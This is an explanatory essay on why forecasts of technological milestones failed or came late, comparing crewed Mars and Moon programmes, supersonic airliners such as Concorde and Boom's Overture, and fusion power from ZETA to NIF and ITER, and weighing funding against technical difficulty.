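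The history of those engines helps separate the two explanations. They heated hydrogen in a reactor and expelled it through a nozzle, a method that needs less propellant than burning it. In three ground tests in 1961 and 1962 the reactor core broke up, and in the first the engine sprayed bits of melting uranium fuel from its nozzle. Kennedy's science advisers and budget officials cited the failures as a reason not to pay for a flight test, though they also feared that one would lead to a costly Mars programme. A test in August 1963 revealed that vibration had caused the damage, and the remedy was fairly simple. That October a manager at Aerojet-General, the company developing the engine, predicted it would fly in 1967. President Johnson cancelled the flight test two months later to save money. Work continued on the ground, and in December 1967 an engine ran for an hour without trouble.

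The engineers solved a hard problem, but the government withdrew the funding for the next step. Even with that funding, they might not have solved the remaining problems. Running an engine for an hour on a test stand in Nevada is much easier than propelling a crew to Mars, and nobody had yet built life support that could run for 18 months without resupply.

The overruns on the shuttle and the station give a rough idea of how much delay the engineering might have caused. The shuttle took 1.8 times as long as the group had forecast. If a Mars programme had started in 1969 and overrun its 15 years by the same factor, it would have landed a crew in 1996. The station took 14 years from approval instead of five, and an overrun by that factor of 2.8 would have put the landing in 2011. A Mars landing is harder than either project, so the programme might have overrun by more or proved impossible with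 the technology of the time. But tight budgets caused some of the delay to the shuttle and the station, so these factors don't measure technical difficulty alone.

The Moon is better evidence than Mars that funding mattered, because technical difficulty can't explain why the landings stopped. NASA landed crews six times between 1969 and 1972, but three further planned missions were cancelled and no astronaut has returned even to lunar orbit. For Mars, difficulty and funding probably both mattered, because a harder mission costs more and takes longer, so more budgets and more presidents have to support it. But the immediate reason nobody landed on Mars in the 1980s is that no government started a programme to do so.

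### Going back to the Moon

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon and back in just under ten days, passing 4,067 miles above the lunar surface. NASA (2026) calls them the first astronauts to travel to the Moon in more than half a century. They tested Orion's life-support system and steered the spacecraft by hand, but they had no lander.

Artemis III, the lander test planned for 2027, was originally supposed to land astronauts on the Moon. NASA (2026) announced on 27 February 2026, while the Artemis II rocket was being repaired, that the landing would move to Artemis IV. The Artemis III crew will practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. NASA followed a similar sequence in the 1960s, when Apollo 9 tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit before anyone tried to land.

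The date of Artemis III has shifted several times. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026) reported one delay in the spring. In September, Isaacman told employees that the mission was about three months behind schedule and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario" (Sauers, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, 2026). A month later, officials said the mission was on track for mid-2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026).

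Much still has to go right after that. NASA won't choose between the two landers until tests make the choice obvious, CBS News reports. Both companies must first fly a lander without a crew, and SpaceX must also fill a fuel depot in Earth orbit with a series of tanker flights, according to ECOticias' *NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III, a 14-day test flight* (2026). In the 1960s, NASA went from its first crewed flight around the Moon to its first landing in seven months. Even if Artemis IV lands on the first day of 2028, the same step will have taken almost 21 months. The Apollo landings show that people can reach the surface, but NASA no longer has the rockets, landers or teams that took them there.

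The political motive has also returned. Isaacman describes a new space race and expects China to be able to land astronauts within three years. He blames the American delay on inertia and bad decisions, some of them NASA's own, and argues that more time and money would not have made the work safer. This is a useful warning against explaining everything by budgets, although a new administrator has an obvious reason to blame earlier management. NASA also forecasts at least one landing every year after 2028. The last Apollo landing came less than three and a half years after the first, so that forecast depends heavily on whether Congress will keep paying after one country wins the race.

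## Speed without enough paying customers: supersonic airliners

Britain and France kept paying for Concorde until it was finished, whereas the United States stopped paying for the next step after Apollo. Concorde's development cost grew from an estimated $400 million in 1965 to $3.25 billion in 1977, and the resulting airliner cruised at twice the speed of sound. Its makers had hoped to sell hundreds, but only 14 entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines.

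### The speed trend

Aircraft had become faster in every decade since the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The American pilot Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier in level flight in 1947, and by the mid-1950s three countries had supersonic fighters. Jets then displaced propeller airliners. Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits* explains that by 1963 it was natural to expect supersonic airliners to spread within a decade or two.

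The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at just under 600, so airliner speeds had roughly tripled in 22 years. At that rate of growth, they would have reached Concorde's 1,350 miles an hour in about 1974, and Concorde entered service in 1976. Extrapolating the trend gave nearly the right date for that speed, but it could not predict how many aircraft airlines would buy.

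It also hid the fact that successive increases in speed saved passengers less and less time. Over 3,500 miles, roughly the distance from New York to London, going from 200 to 600 miles an hour saves almost 12 hours, while going from 600 to 1,350 saves just over three.

Airlines had another reason to want speed, since a fast aircraft can make more trips. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)'s *Summary of Findings*, part of a 1980 study for the US Congress, an aircraft flying at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) can carry twice as many long-distance passengers a day as a subsonic one of the same size. The OTA added that operating costs had so far risen too much for this to pay.

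### Forecasts before and after the first flight

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | British advisory committee | A market for 150 to 500 supersonic aircraft |
| 1960s | Studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 25 to 125 aircraft at first, later 500, eventually over 800 |
| 1967 | Airline association's technical conference | 1,250 aircraft between 1972 and 1978 |
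| May 1967 | British and French industry officials | 350 Concordes by 1980 |
| 1980 | OTA | About 400 successors to Concorde between 1990 and 2010, on conditions |

The figure of 1,250 comes from FlightGlobal, which adds that the British Aircraft Corporation, one of Concorde's two builders, expected to sell "at least 250" Concordes. The FAA's figure of 500 is usually quoted as a forecast for 1990. The FAA's studies are hard to date exactly, but *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a chapter of the OTA study, cites them to help explain why the FAA chose Boeing in December 1966 to build an American supersonic airliner, the 2707.

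Optimism about supersonic airliners peaked before Concorde's first flight in March 1969. Forecasters in the mid-1960s relied on the speed trend and on older milestones such as Yeager's flight. By the end of the decade, the British Aircraft Corporation had lowered its projection to between 200 and 250 Concordes.

The builders were also too optimistic about the engineering, though by much less. In May 1967 they planned to fly the first prototype on 28 February 1968, according to Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015). The flight took 21 months to happen instead of the nine they had planned.

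The rise in the FAA's forecasts deserves suspicion because the agency commissioned these studies while its leaders were publicly promoting the aircraft. Under the American programme's terms, the government would have recovered its investment on delivery of the 300th aircraft, so taxpayers would have lost money at 25 to 125 sales, while the programme would have paid for itself at 500.

Airline reservations were weaker support for the high numbers than they seemed. *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, Sakade's study based on British government archives, counts options on 74 Concordes and 122 Boeings. The airlines had put down only $81 million for the Boeings, or about $660,000 for each aircraft, which would have cost tens of millions. An airline that doubted the aircraft would succeed might still have paid that much to avoid being last in the queue.

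The OTA's forecast is the only one in the table made after Concorde entered service, and it was more careful than the others. It assumed that someone could build an economical and sufficiently quiet successor, which would fly supersonically only over water. Nobody built one, so the outcome doesn't refute the estimate. The OTA also put the cost of design and tooling at $7–9 billion, more than any one company could raise, and expected subsonic aircraft to dominate for the rest of the century. If a reader thought the forecast's conditions had a one-in-ten chance of being met, the average expected number of aircraft would have been 40, but the most likely number would have been zero.

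### Why supersonic flight costs more

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns its own pressure waves, which pile up into shock waves. Creating these shock waves takes energy, which adds drag. Engineers compare designs by their lift-to-drag ratio, the weight an aircraft supports for each unit of drag. Concorde's ratio in supersonic cruise was about 7.5, while a Boeing 747's is about 17.

If two aircraft carry the same share of their weight as fuel, their ranges are in proportion to:

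speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust

Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a 747 and had 0.44 times its lift-to-drag ratio. The effects of these two differences on range nearly cancel (2.4 × 0.44 is 1.06). But Concorde's engines burned almost twice as much fuel per unit of thrust, so with the same share of its weight as fuel, it could fly little more than half as far.

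Concorde needed about half its take-off weight in fuel to cross the Atlantic. Fuel, structure and engines left only about 6 per cent for passengers and cargo, compared with 20 per cent on a 747. This left little room for error. If the structure grew by 1 per cent of take-off weight, Concorde would lose a sixth of its payload, compared with a twentieth for a 747. With 2 per cent less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

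A supersonic airliner must also take off, climb and land at ordinary speeds, which call for a different shape. Thin, swept-back wings suit supersonic flight but give poor lift at low speed. Concorde's designers used a narrow triangular wing. When the aircraft raised its nose, the air swirling above the wing gave it enough lift to land.

The engines pose a similar problem. Modern airliners have wide engines that push a large volume of air fairly slowly, which saves fuel and makes less noise. The Conversation's *Commercial supersonic aircraft could return to the skies* explains that these engines would cause too much drag at supersonic speed. Designers can narrow them, but then the aircraft is louder at airports and less efficient at low speed.

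### The cost of a seat

A Concorde cost about twice as much to operate as a 747 and had about a quarter as many seats. If it cost twice as much per flight, each seat cost about eight times as much as a seat on a 747. But the figure could be per hour, and Concorde spent only about half as long in the air, so a seat may have cost only about four times as much.

Empty seats made this worse. In its first years, Concorde flew slightly under half full across all routes, compared with about 70 per cent over the North Atlantic. British Airways had planned to fly each aircraft 7.5 hours a day but managed only 2.6, so each flying hour had to cover nearly three times as much of the purchase price as planned.

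Many passengers would pay something to save three hours, but few would pay several times the usual fare. Airlines could have learned this without flying Concorde, and some people did the calculations early.

### The people who doubted it

British manufacturers were sceptical from the beginning. The first proposals implied that a supersonic flight from London to New York would cost five times as much to operate as one by the subsonic jets then in service. The OTA's chapter reports that studies for the FAA by the RAND Corporation in 1962 and the Stanford Research Institute in 1963 both found "no direct economic justification" for an American programme.

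The most powerful doubter was Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, who chaired President Johnson's advisory committee on the project. McNamara thought that only profit could justify a supersonic airliner and that it would never make any. He also had secret evidence on the engineering from the A-12, a supersonic spy plane the CIA was developing. The A-12 needed a year and 66 flights to get from Mach 2 to Mach 3, and its wiring disintegrated in the heat when it first cruised at Mach 3.1. McNamara postponed the airliner prototypes in the hope that technology would catch up.

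He was right about profits, but Concorde's engineering record was better than the A-12's troubles might have led him to expect. This was partly because its designers kept to about Mach 2, where ordinary aluminium alloys can stand the heat.

Boeing's behaviour is harder to interpret. Joe Sutter, who led the design of the 747, had trouble recruiting engineers because many thought the supersonic aircraft would take all the business. FlightGlobal says Boeing made the 747's cabin wide enough for two freight containers side by side because it expected the 747 to end up carrying cargo. Yet Boeing funded the 747 with its own money and resisted paying even a quarter of the cost of the supersonic 2707. Its managers may well have believed in supersonic travel, but they wanted the government to take the risk.

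### Booms over cities

A supersonic aircraft's shock waves reach the ground as a sonic boom, a bang heard along the aircraft's whole supersonic path. The United States tested public reactions to the booms over several cities. In St Louis in the early 1960s, 90 per cent of the residents interviewed said the booms interfered with them in some way, and 35 per cent found the booms annoying.

The longest test took place over Oklahoma City in 1964, when military aircraft made 1,253 booms in six months. Prisco reports in *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* that 73 per cent of residents surveyed afterwards felt they could live with the booms. The FAA also took about 12,400 complaint calls and had to pay for some damaged windows and walls. An airline route exposes everyone beneath it to the boom. At the survey's rate, if ten million people lived under the flight paths,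 2.7 million would find the noise unacceptable.

Forecasters had these results by 1967. The officials who projected 350 Concordes warned that sales could be up to 40 per cent lower if sonic booms kept the aircraft from flying supersonically over land. Boeing eventually accepted that the 2707 could fly supersonically only over water, which removed about a third of the trips in the original market estimates.

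By then the 2707 was in trouble for other reasons. Boeing had won with a design whose wings swung back for high speed, but the mechanism added 25 tons, and in 1968 the company started again with fixed wings. In late 1969 the government demanded quieter take-offs, which meant a heavier engine and wing. The aircraft would now have carried two-thirds as many passengers as a 747 and cost twice as much to buy, or three times as much per seat. Boeing told officials that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production.

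Environmental groups also campaigned against the project, partly because they feared it would damage the ozone layer, a fear the OTA later judged overblown. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 203 to stop the funding, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land two years later.

### Did regulation stop supersonic travel?

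Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* argues that a supersonic transport (SST) need not be uneconomic, and that the main obstacles were politics, business interests and the bans on overland supersonic flight in the United States and Europe.

The American ban came after the American cancellation, so it can't have directly caused it, although people on the project expected a ban. The industry's own figures give a rough measure of the ban's effect on Concorde. A 40 per cent cut would have reduced sales from 350 to 210. Airlines put 14 into service, so on those figures the ban explains at most 140 of the 336-aircraft shortfall. The forecasters may have underestimated the harm, since losing some customers raises the price for the rest, but they would have had to be wrong by a very large factor for the ban to explain the whole shortfall.

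The ocean routes are a better test because the overland ban didn't apply there. London to New York was close to ideal, with wealthy business travellers and a coast near each end. It was the only route that made money in the early years. British Airways later ran Concorde at a profit by dropping most other routes and raising fares, but that profit excludes the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. Concorde's range was too short for longer ocean routes. Flights to Rio de Janeiro stopped at Dakar and flights to Caracas stopped in the Azores, which used up some of the time saved.

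British ministers had drawn the same conclusion before the American ban and the 1973 oil crisis. Sakade quotes a September 1970 Cabinet memorandum advising that any further spending on Concorde would be a loss even on the most favourable assumptions. Britain carried on mainly because its 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause and because it was negotiating to join the European Economic Community.

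The Soviet Union had no such ban and flew the Tu-144 with passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata. Aeroflot gave the aircraft up, and the airline's head of operations later said it had become too expensive to run. This is weaker evidence, since the Tu-144 was a worse aircraft than Concorde, so loud inside that passengers passed notes to each other.

The case against regulation still has some merit. Airport noise rules apply to aircraft on ocean routes too, and the narrow engines needed for supersonic flight make those rules hard to meet. New York's port authority kept Concorde out of Kennedy airport until late 1977. In the 1990s a NASA programme aimed to develop a 300-seat aircraft for ocean routes, with fares only 20 per cent above normal. It ended after Boeing concluded that such an aircraft would have to match the best subsonic ones for noise and cost. Smithsonian magazine blames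 the choice of such a large aircraft and suggests that a small business jet would have been feasible.

But the magazine also calls a supersonic airliner that can't fly fast over land "an economic non-starter", which implies that ocean routes alone would not have supported one, at least with the aircraft anyone knew how to build. Several times as many Concordes might have been sold if they had been allowed to fly fast over land. But a seat would still have cost more than one on a 747, and the forecasts of 500 or 1,250 aircraft depended on fares that ordinary passengers would pay.

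### The new attempt

*Supersonic jets are making a comeback* (Gray, 2018) reported that Boom Supersonic planned to start commercial flights in 2023. Boom has not yet carried passengers, so that forecast was at least three years too early. In January 2025 the company's one-seat test aircraft, the XB-1, flew faster than Mach 1. Boom was then aiming to carry passengers by 2029, but it had already given that date in 2021, when United Airlines announced its order, so the flight did not prompt the forecast.

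Boom's planned airliner, Overture, has to do much more than the XB-1 demonstrated. It is meant to carry 60 to 80 people at Mach 1.7, and needs an engine that doesn't yet exist. Prisco reports that the major engine makers all declined to supply one because they considered the project too risky and too small, so Boom is developing its own.

The engine core that Boom first fired in November 2026 will also go into a 42-megawatt generator for data centres. In *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, Ryan (2026) notes that the company still has to test the core further, build complete engines and, for Overture, have the aircraft certified. Boom has reported $1.2 billion in generator orders, according to Aerospace America. These orders could pay for the engine without any airline ticket sales, but they are not evidence of demand for fast flights.

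Boom also wants to fly supersonically over land using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so shock waves from a high aircraft bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, they never reach the surface as a boom. The XB-1 did this in February 2025. The method works at about Mach 1.1, or up to Mach 1.3 by Boom's estimate, and on some days the weather rules it out. An aircraft flying 35 per cent faster than today's airliners would cut a five-hour flight to about three hours and 40 minutes. Boom says Overture will use up to three times as much fuel as current airliners.

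NASA is trying to soften the sonic boom by changing the aircraft's shape. Its X-59, which has a very long nose and no forward window, spreads out the shock waves, which should reach the ground as a thump like a car door closing 20 feet away. NASA says the X-59 first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, and it plans to fly the aircraft over communities and survey the residents. The X-59 is a research aircraft, and NASA doesn't present it as an airliner prototype.

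On 30 June 2026 the US government announced a proposal to replace the 1973 ban. Under the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the limit would apply to pressure on the ground instead of speed. Operators could exceed Mach 1 over land if the boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The Oklahoma City booms reached 1.6. The limit suits Mach cutoff, but the FAA says it would not permit low-boom aircraft whose thump exceeds it. The agency also does not expect anyone to apply for certification of a new design because of this rule alone, since take-off and landing noise needs a separate rule. It aims to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to Walsh's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (2026).

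If the rule takes effect, airlines' orders could show whether the overland ban was what kept them away. So far United has agreed to take 15 Overtures if they meet its requirements, with an option on 35 more. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that in October 2026 United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said of the 2029 date, "It's not going to happen in '29". Conditional orders are weak evidence of demand, since airlines still held reservations for 122 of Boeing's supersonic airliners when Congress cancelled the programme.

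## A scientific threshold far from a working product: fusion power

Supersonic airliners worked, but most airlines chose not to buy them. Power companies would probably buy a fusion plant that ran reliably at a competitive price, but nobody has built one. Physicists have announced several fusion breakthroughs since 1958, and outsiders could not easily tell how far each was from a power station.

### What fusion requires

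Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot for them to collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei.

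In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out when a plasma would produce as much energy as it took to heat it. The Lawson criterion depends on the plasma's temperature, density and confinement time, which is roughly how long it holds its heat. Physicists often multiply the three to get the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate the triple products an ideal deuterium-tritium plasma needs at about 160 million degrees Celsius. At 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³, fusion releases as much energy as the fuel absorbs. At 2.9 × 10²¹, the plasma stays hot without outside heating, which is one meaning of *ignition*.

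Fusion fuel can make up for low density by staying together longer, and the reverse. Magnets can hold a thin plasma for a second or so, while lasers can crush a pellet to an enormous density for about a ten-billionth of a second. Temperature is less flexible, because fuel that is too cool hardly fuses however long it stays together.

"Energy gain" has several meanings, depending on where the accountant draws the boundary:

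- *Fuel gain* is the fusion energy divided by the energy the fuel absorbs.
- *Scientific gain* divides it by all the heating energy that reaches the plasma vessel or laser target, including what the fuel fails to absorb.
- *Wall-plug gain* divides it by the electricity the laboratory draws to produce that heating.
- *Engineering gain* applies to a power plant. It is the electricity sent to the grid divided by the electricity the plant uses to run itself.

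Wurzel and Hsu connect the plant to the physics with a short formula:

engineering gain = e × h × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

Here h is the share of the plant's own electricity that arrives as heating, and e is the share of the resulting heat that the turbines turn into electricity. The "+ 1" accounts for the heating energy, which also comes out as heat. If e is 0.4, as in an ordinary steam plant, a magnetic machine with an h of 0.5 needs a scientific gain of 4 just to power itself, and a laser plant with an h of 0.1 needs 24. To have a useful amount of electricity left to sell, they would need gains of about 20 and 100, respectively.

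### Bhabha and ZETA

In August 1955, while presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. His prediction, often quoted as the first failed fusion forecast, came before any success in controlled fusion. The hydrogen bomb had shown only that fusion could release energy in an explosion. Progress in fission may have encouraged such optimism more than the bomb did, since engineers had gone from the first reactor in 1942 to one that supplied a grid in 1954.

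Bhabha also predicted a method rather than a power station. If the first megawatt of controlled fusion power counts, the method came in 1991, 16 years later than he predicted. If the method had to release more energy than it took to heat the target, it came 47 years later than he predicted.

The first celebrated milestone was false. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell in England, passed a large electric current through a gas to squeeze the gas with the current's magnetic field. The machine started up in August 1957 and soon produced neutrons, a sign of fusion. When Harwell announced the result in January 1958, its director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot plasma, and thought practical power was about 20 years away. Newspapers ranked the achievement above Sputnik.

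Harwell withdrew the claim that May. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated a few nuclei to high speed, and these had produced the neutrons while the rest of the gas stayed too cool to do so. The source of the neutrons was crucial to any forecast because a hotter plasma would yield far more fusion of the kind Cockcroft had hoped for, whereas instabilities offered no such route to a reactor.

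ZETA's result would have been weak evidence for fusion power in 20 years even if it had been correct. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, ZETA's triple product is 9.0 × 10¹⁴, about 500,000 times too small for a fuel gain of 1. If the gas had reached the five million degrees that Harwell believed possible, the triple product would still have been about 100,000 times too small.

Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA work, was more careful at the next Geneva conference that September. He said nobody could yet tell whether fusion would generate electricity. He expected an answer within a decade and thought it would take another ten years to learn whether the electricity would be worth buying.

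### Fast progress, then a plateau

Soviet physicists had meanwhile developed the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds plasma in place with strong magnets and a current through the plasma itself. In 1968 they reported that electrons in their T-3 tokamak had reached about ten million degrees. After ZETA, many Western physicists were sceptical, so a British team took a laser to Moscow to measure the temperature. The team confirmed the Soviet result in 1969, and laboratories around the world began building tokamaks.

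Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, gave no date for fusion power and liked to say that it would be ready when society needed it. American planners gave dates that depended on budgets in a 1976 plan. The record tokamaks in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, show that the planners had an impressive trend to work from.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Increase over the row above |
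|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (not a tokamak) | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 22-fold |
| 1976 | PLT, Princeton | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 160-fold |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 38-fold |
| 1991 | JET, England | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5-fold |
| 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.3-fold |

Between 1969 and 1984 the record doubled about every 14 months. A forecaster who extended that trend from 1984 would have expected a tokamak to reach the ideal ignition value by about 1990. Instead the doubling time lengthened to four years, and after 1995 the record stopped rising. No tokamak in the 2025 compilation has beaten TFTR's figure.

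The triple product overstates some results and understates others. TFTR set its record with a plasma at roughly 500 million degrees, far hotter than a reactor would want, and that shot's scientific gain was only 0.16. TFTR's best gain was 0.28, in 1994. JET, a European machine, reached 0.63 in 1997 without setting a triple-product record. Shots in JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, produced 59 and 69 megajoules, the most fusion energy of any tokamak shots, but the physicists were practising long pulses for a future machine, not trying for high gain. Progress did not stop altogether in 1995, but no tokamak has reached a scientific gain of 1.

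These milestones of the 1990s led to differing forecasts. In early 1991, before JET first used tritium, the American government's energy strategy aimed for a demonstration plant around 2025 and a commercial one around 2040. JET's experiment that November produced 1.7 megawatts of fusion power, with a gain of 0.12. The following year Congress passed an energy law calling for a demonstration by 2010 that commercial fusion electricity was practicable. Although this date was earlier and followed a success, Congress was setting a goal rather than making a forecast, and it soon cut the budget for reaching it.

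### The 2022 laser shot

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, heating its inside wall until it gives off X-rays. The X-rays burn away the surface of a fuel capsule, and the recoil drives the fuel inwards. The centre of the fuel gets hot enough to fuse first and then heats the denser fuel around it, until all the fuel flies apart.

NIF's managers planned to reach a scientific gain above 1 by the end of September 2012. A year after that deadline, the best shot had a gain of about 0.01. NIF's physicists could still report that the fuel had released more energy than it absorbed, because only a small fraction of the laser energy reached the fuel.

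On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and fusion released 3.15. The gain from this shot varies widely depending on where the input energy is measured. The first row of the table uses Wurzel and Hsu's typical figure for this method, in which the fuel absorbs 0.9 per cent of the laser energy.

| Fusion energy compared with | Energy in | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy absorbed by the fuel | About 0.018 megajoules | About 170 |
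| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 megajoules | 1.54 |
| Electricity drawn from the grid | About 300 megajoules | About 0.01 |

NIF has no turbines, but if it had captured all the heat and converted 40 per cent of it to electricity, the shot would have produced 2.1 megajoules of electricity, or 0.7 per cent of what the lasers used.

NIF's builders designed it for nuclear weapons research and had little reason to make its lasers efficient. Critics who use the 300 megajoules to dismiss the scientific result are therefore being unfair, but the figure matters for forecasting a power plant. Wurzel and Hsu regard a wall-plug gain of 1 as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, and suggest that practical power needs about 10. NIF's wall-plug gain in 2022 was nearly 1,000 times lower than that.

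The scientists quickly improved on that result, and by April 2025 the record scientific gain was 4.13, from a yield of 8.6 megajoules. If the lasers still drew about 300 megajoules, the remaining shortfall was about 350-fold. Lasers that were 10 per cent efficient would reduce it by a factor of 15, and the scientific gain would have to rise to 100 to provide the remaining factor of 24. Improving the lasers looks easier than raising the gain, since other designs are already much more efficient than NIF's.

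The forecasts around the announcement varied more than the headlines did. Jennifer Granholm, the US energy secretary, cited President Biden's goal of commercial fusion within a decade, but the White House had set that goal in March 2022, nine months before the shot. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, said that a few decades of research with enough investment could make a power plant possible, whereas people there used to say five decades. Budil's forecast is therefore better evidence of how an informed person revised a date after the milestone, and it was still far more cautious than Biden's goal.

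### What a power plant still needed

A laser power station would have to fire about ten times a second. NIF fires a few hundred shots a year, and a power station would fire that many in under a minute. NIF's results also vary widely. By April 2025, eight shots had exceeded a scientific gain of 1, with gains from 1.26 to 4.13, while others aimed at high gain had fallen short.

The fuel targets must also become very cheap. Suppose each shot uses 2 megajoules of laser light, the scientific gain is 100, and the lasers are 10 per cent efficient. The plant gets about 81 megajoules of electricity from the heat and spends 20 on the lasers, which leaves 61, or 17 kilowatt-hours. At a wholesale price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity sells for about 85 cents. Each target can cost only a fraction of that, and the plant needs 864,000 of them a day. NIF's targets are made to high precision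 and cost thousands of dollars each.

Magnetic machines avoid both problems but share the rest. Tritium is radioactive, half of it decays every 12 years, and hardly any exists in nature. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so designers must add materials that multiply neutrons to replace those that escape. No one has run a blanket that replaces all the tritium a reactor burns. In November 2026, Britain's fusion agency was still looking for a company to develop one, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026).

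The neutrons also knock atoms out of place in the reactor's walls, which weakens the metal and makes it radioactive. Workers can't go inside to replace the metal, so robots must do it, and the plant earns nothing while they work.

Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and social acceptance as equally important measures. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen methods with weaker physics results than tokamaks or lasers because they expect the resulting plants to be cheaper or more socially acceptable. Forecasters may therefore learn little about the first plant to sell power from a record set with one method.

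### Was fusion starved of money?

Supporters of fusion have a serious reply to jokes about broken promises, because the 1976 US fusion plan made its dates depend on funding. The plan, from a predecessor of the Department of Energy, had five schedules. With the largest useful budget, the planners expected a demonstration plant in 1990. With smaller budgets, they expected one in 1993, 1998 or 2005. If funding stayed level, they expected never to build one.

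Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it never provided the money. Oil became cheaper, and the annual budget for magnetic fusion fell from about $470 million in 1984 to about $230 million in 1997, even before adjusting for inflation. The forecast depended on funding that never came, so the missing plant doesn't refute it, just as the missed Mars dates after Apollo don't refute NASA's forecasts. Fusion planners had a better reason than NASA's to expect more money, because their budgets had grown several-fold since 1970.

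The lowest schedule seems to have come true. But someone who thought fusion was simply too hard would also have predicted no plant by now, so the outcome doesn't show whether the obstacle was funding or difficulty. The steps that governments did pay for are more informative. Princeton built TFTR to reach a scientific gain of about 1, and it got 0.28. NIF had steady support from the weapons programme and still reached its goal ten years late. In both cases the physics was harder than the planners had expected.

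Money probably explains more of the plateau after 1995. Governments had approved TFTR and JET in the 1970s, but physicists had to wait decades for a larger tokamak, which they knew should hold its heat longer. The difficulty and the funding were linked, however, because the next machine was so expensive that no country wanted to build it alone. With the budgets of the 1976 plan, physicists would surely have learned sooner whether it worked. It is much more doubtful that they would have had a power plant by 1998, since they would also have had to solve the tritium and materials problems in those 22 years.

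### Fusion in late 2026

That larger machine is ITER, which 33 countries are building in southern France. It should reach a gain of 10 but will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. They now plan to start research in 2034 and, according to Wurzel and Hsu, to reach full performance in 2039. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that the estimated cost of Europe's share alone has risen to €25.8 billion.

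SPARC, a smaller tokamak in Massachusetts, uses stronger magnets to hold the plasma. Its builder, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, once planned to run it in 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu now list it for 2027. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) says that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy so far and that SPARC will be the next. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the company has already applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s.

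Helion, based in Washington State, has a much earlier target, having agreed in May 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Helion fires two rings of plasma into each other, compresses them with magnets, and aims to recover electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water. Direct recovery could make scientific breakeven unnecessary. In an example from Wurzel and Hsu, a plant that recovers 95 per cent of its output as electricity and turns 90 per cent of its input electricity into heating can produce net electricity with a scientific gain of only 0.5. However, Helion wants to use a fuel that is harder to fuse, deuterium and helium-3, which needs a triple product almost 50 times higher than deuterium and tritium to reach a fuel gain of 1.

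Helion had expected to show net electricity from its test machine in 2024 but did not. It has since received state licences to handle radioactive material at its planned plant (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). But in September 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging about when it would sell power. Investors don't seem to mind, as Helion enlarged its latest funding round to $500 million a week later (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

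Commonwealth had raised another $1 billion that summer, and Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes the enthusiasm to AI's electricity needs. Funding and demand look stronger than they did in the 1990s, but this investment doesn't show that the remaining engineering will work.

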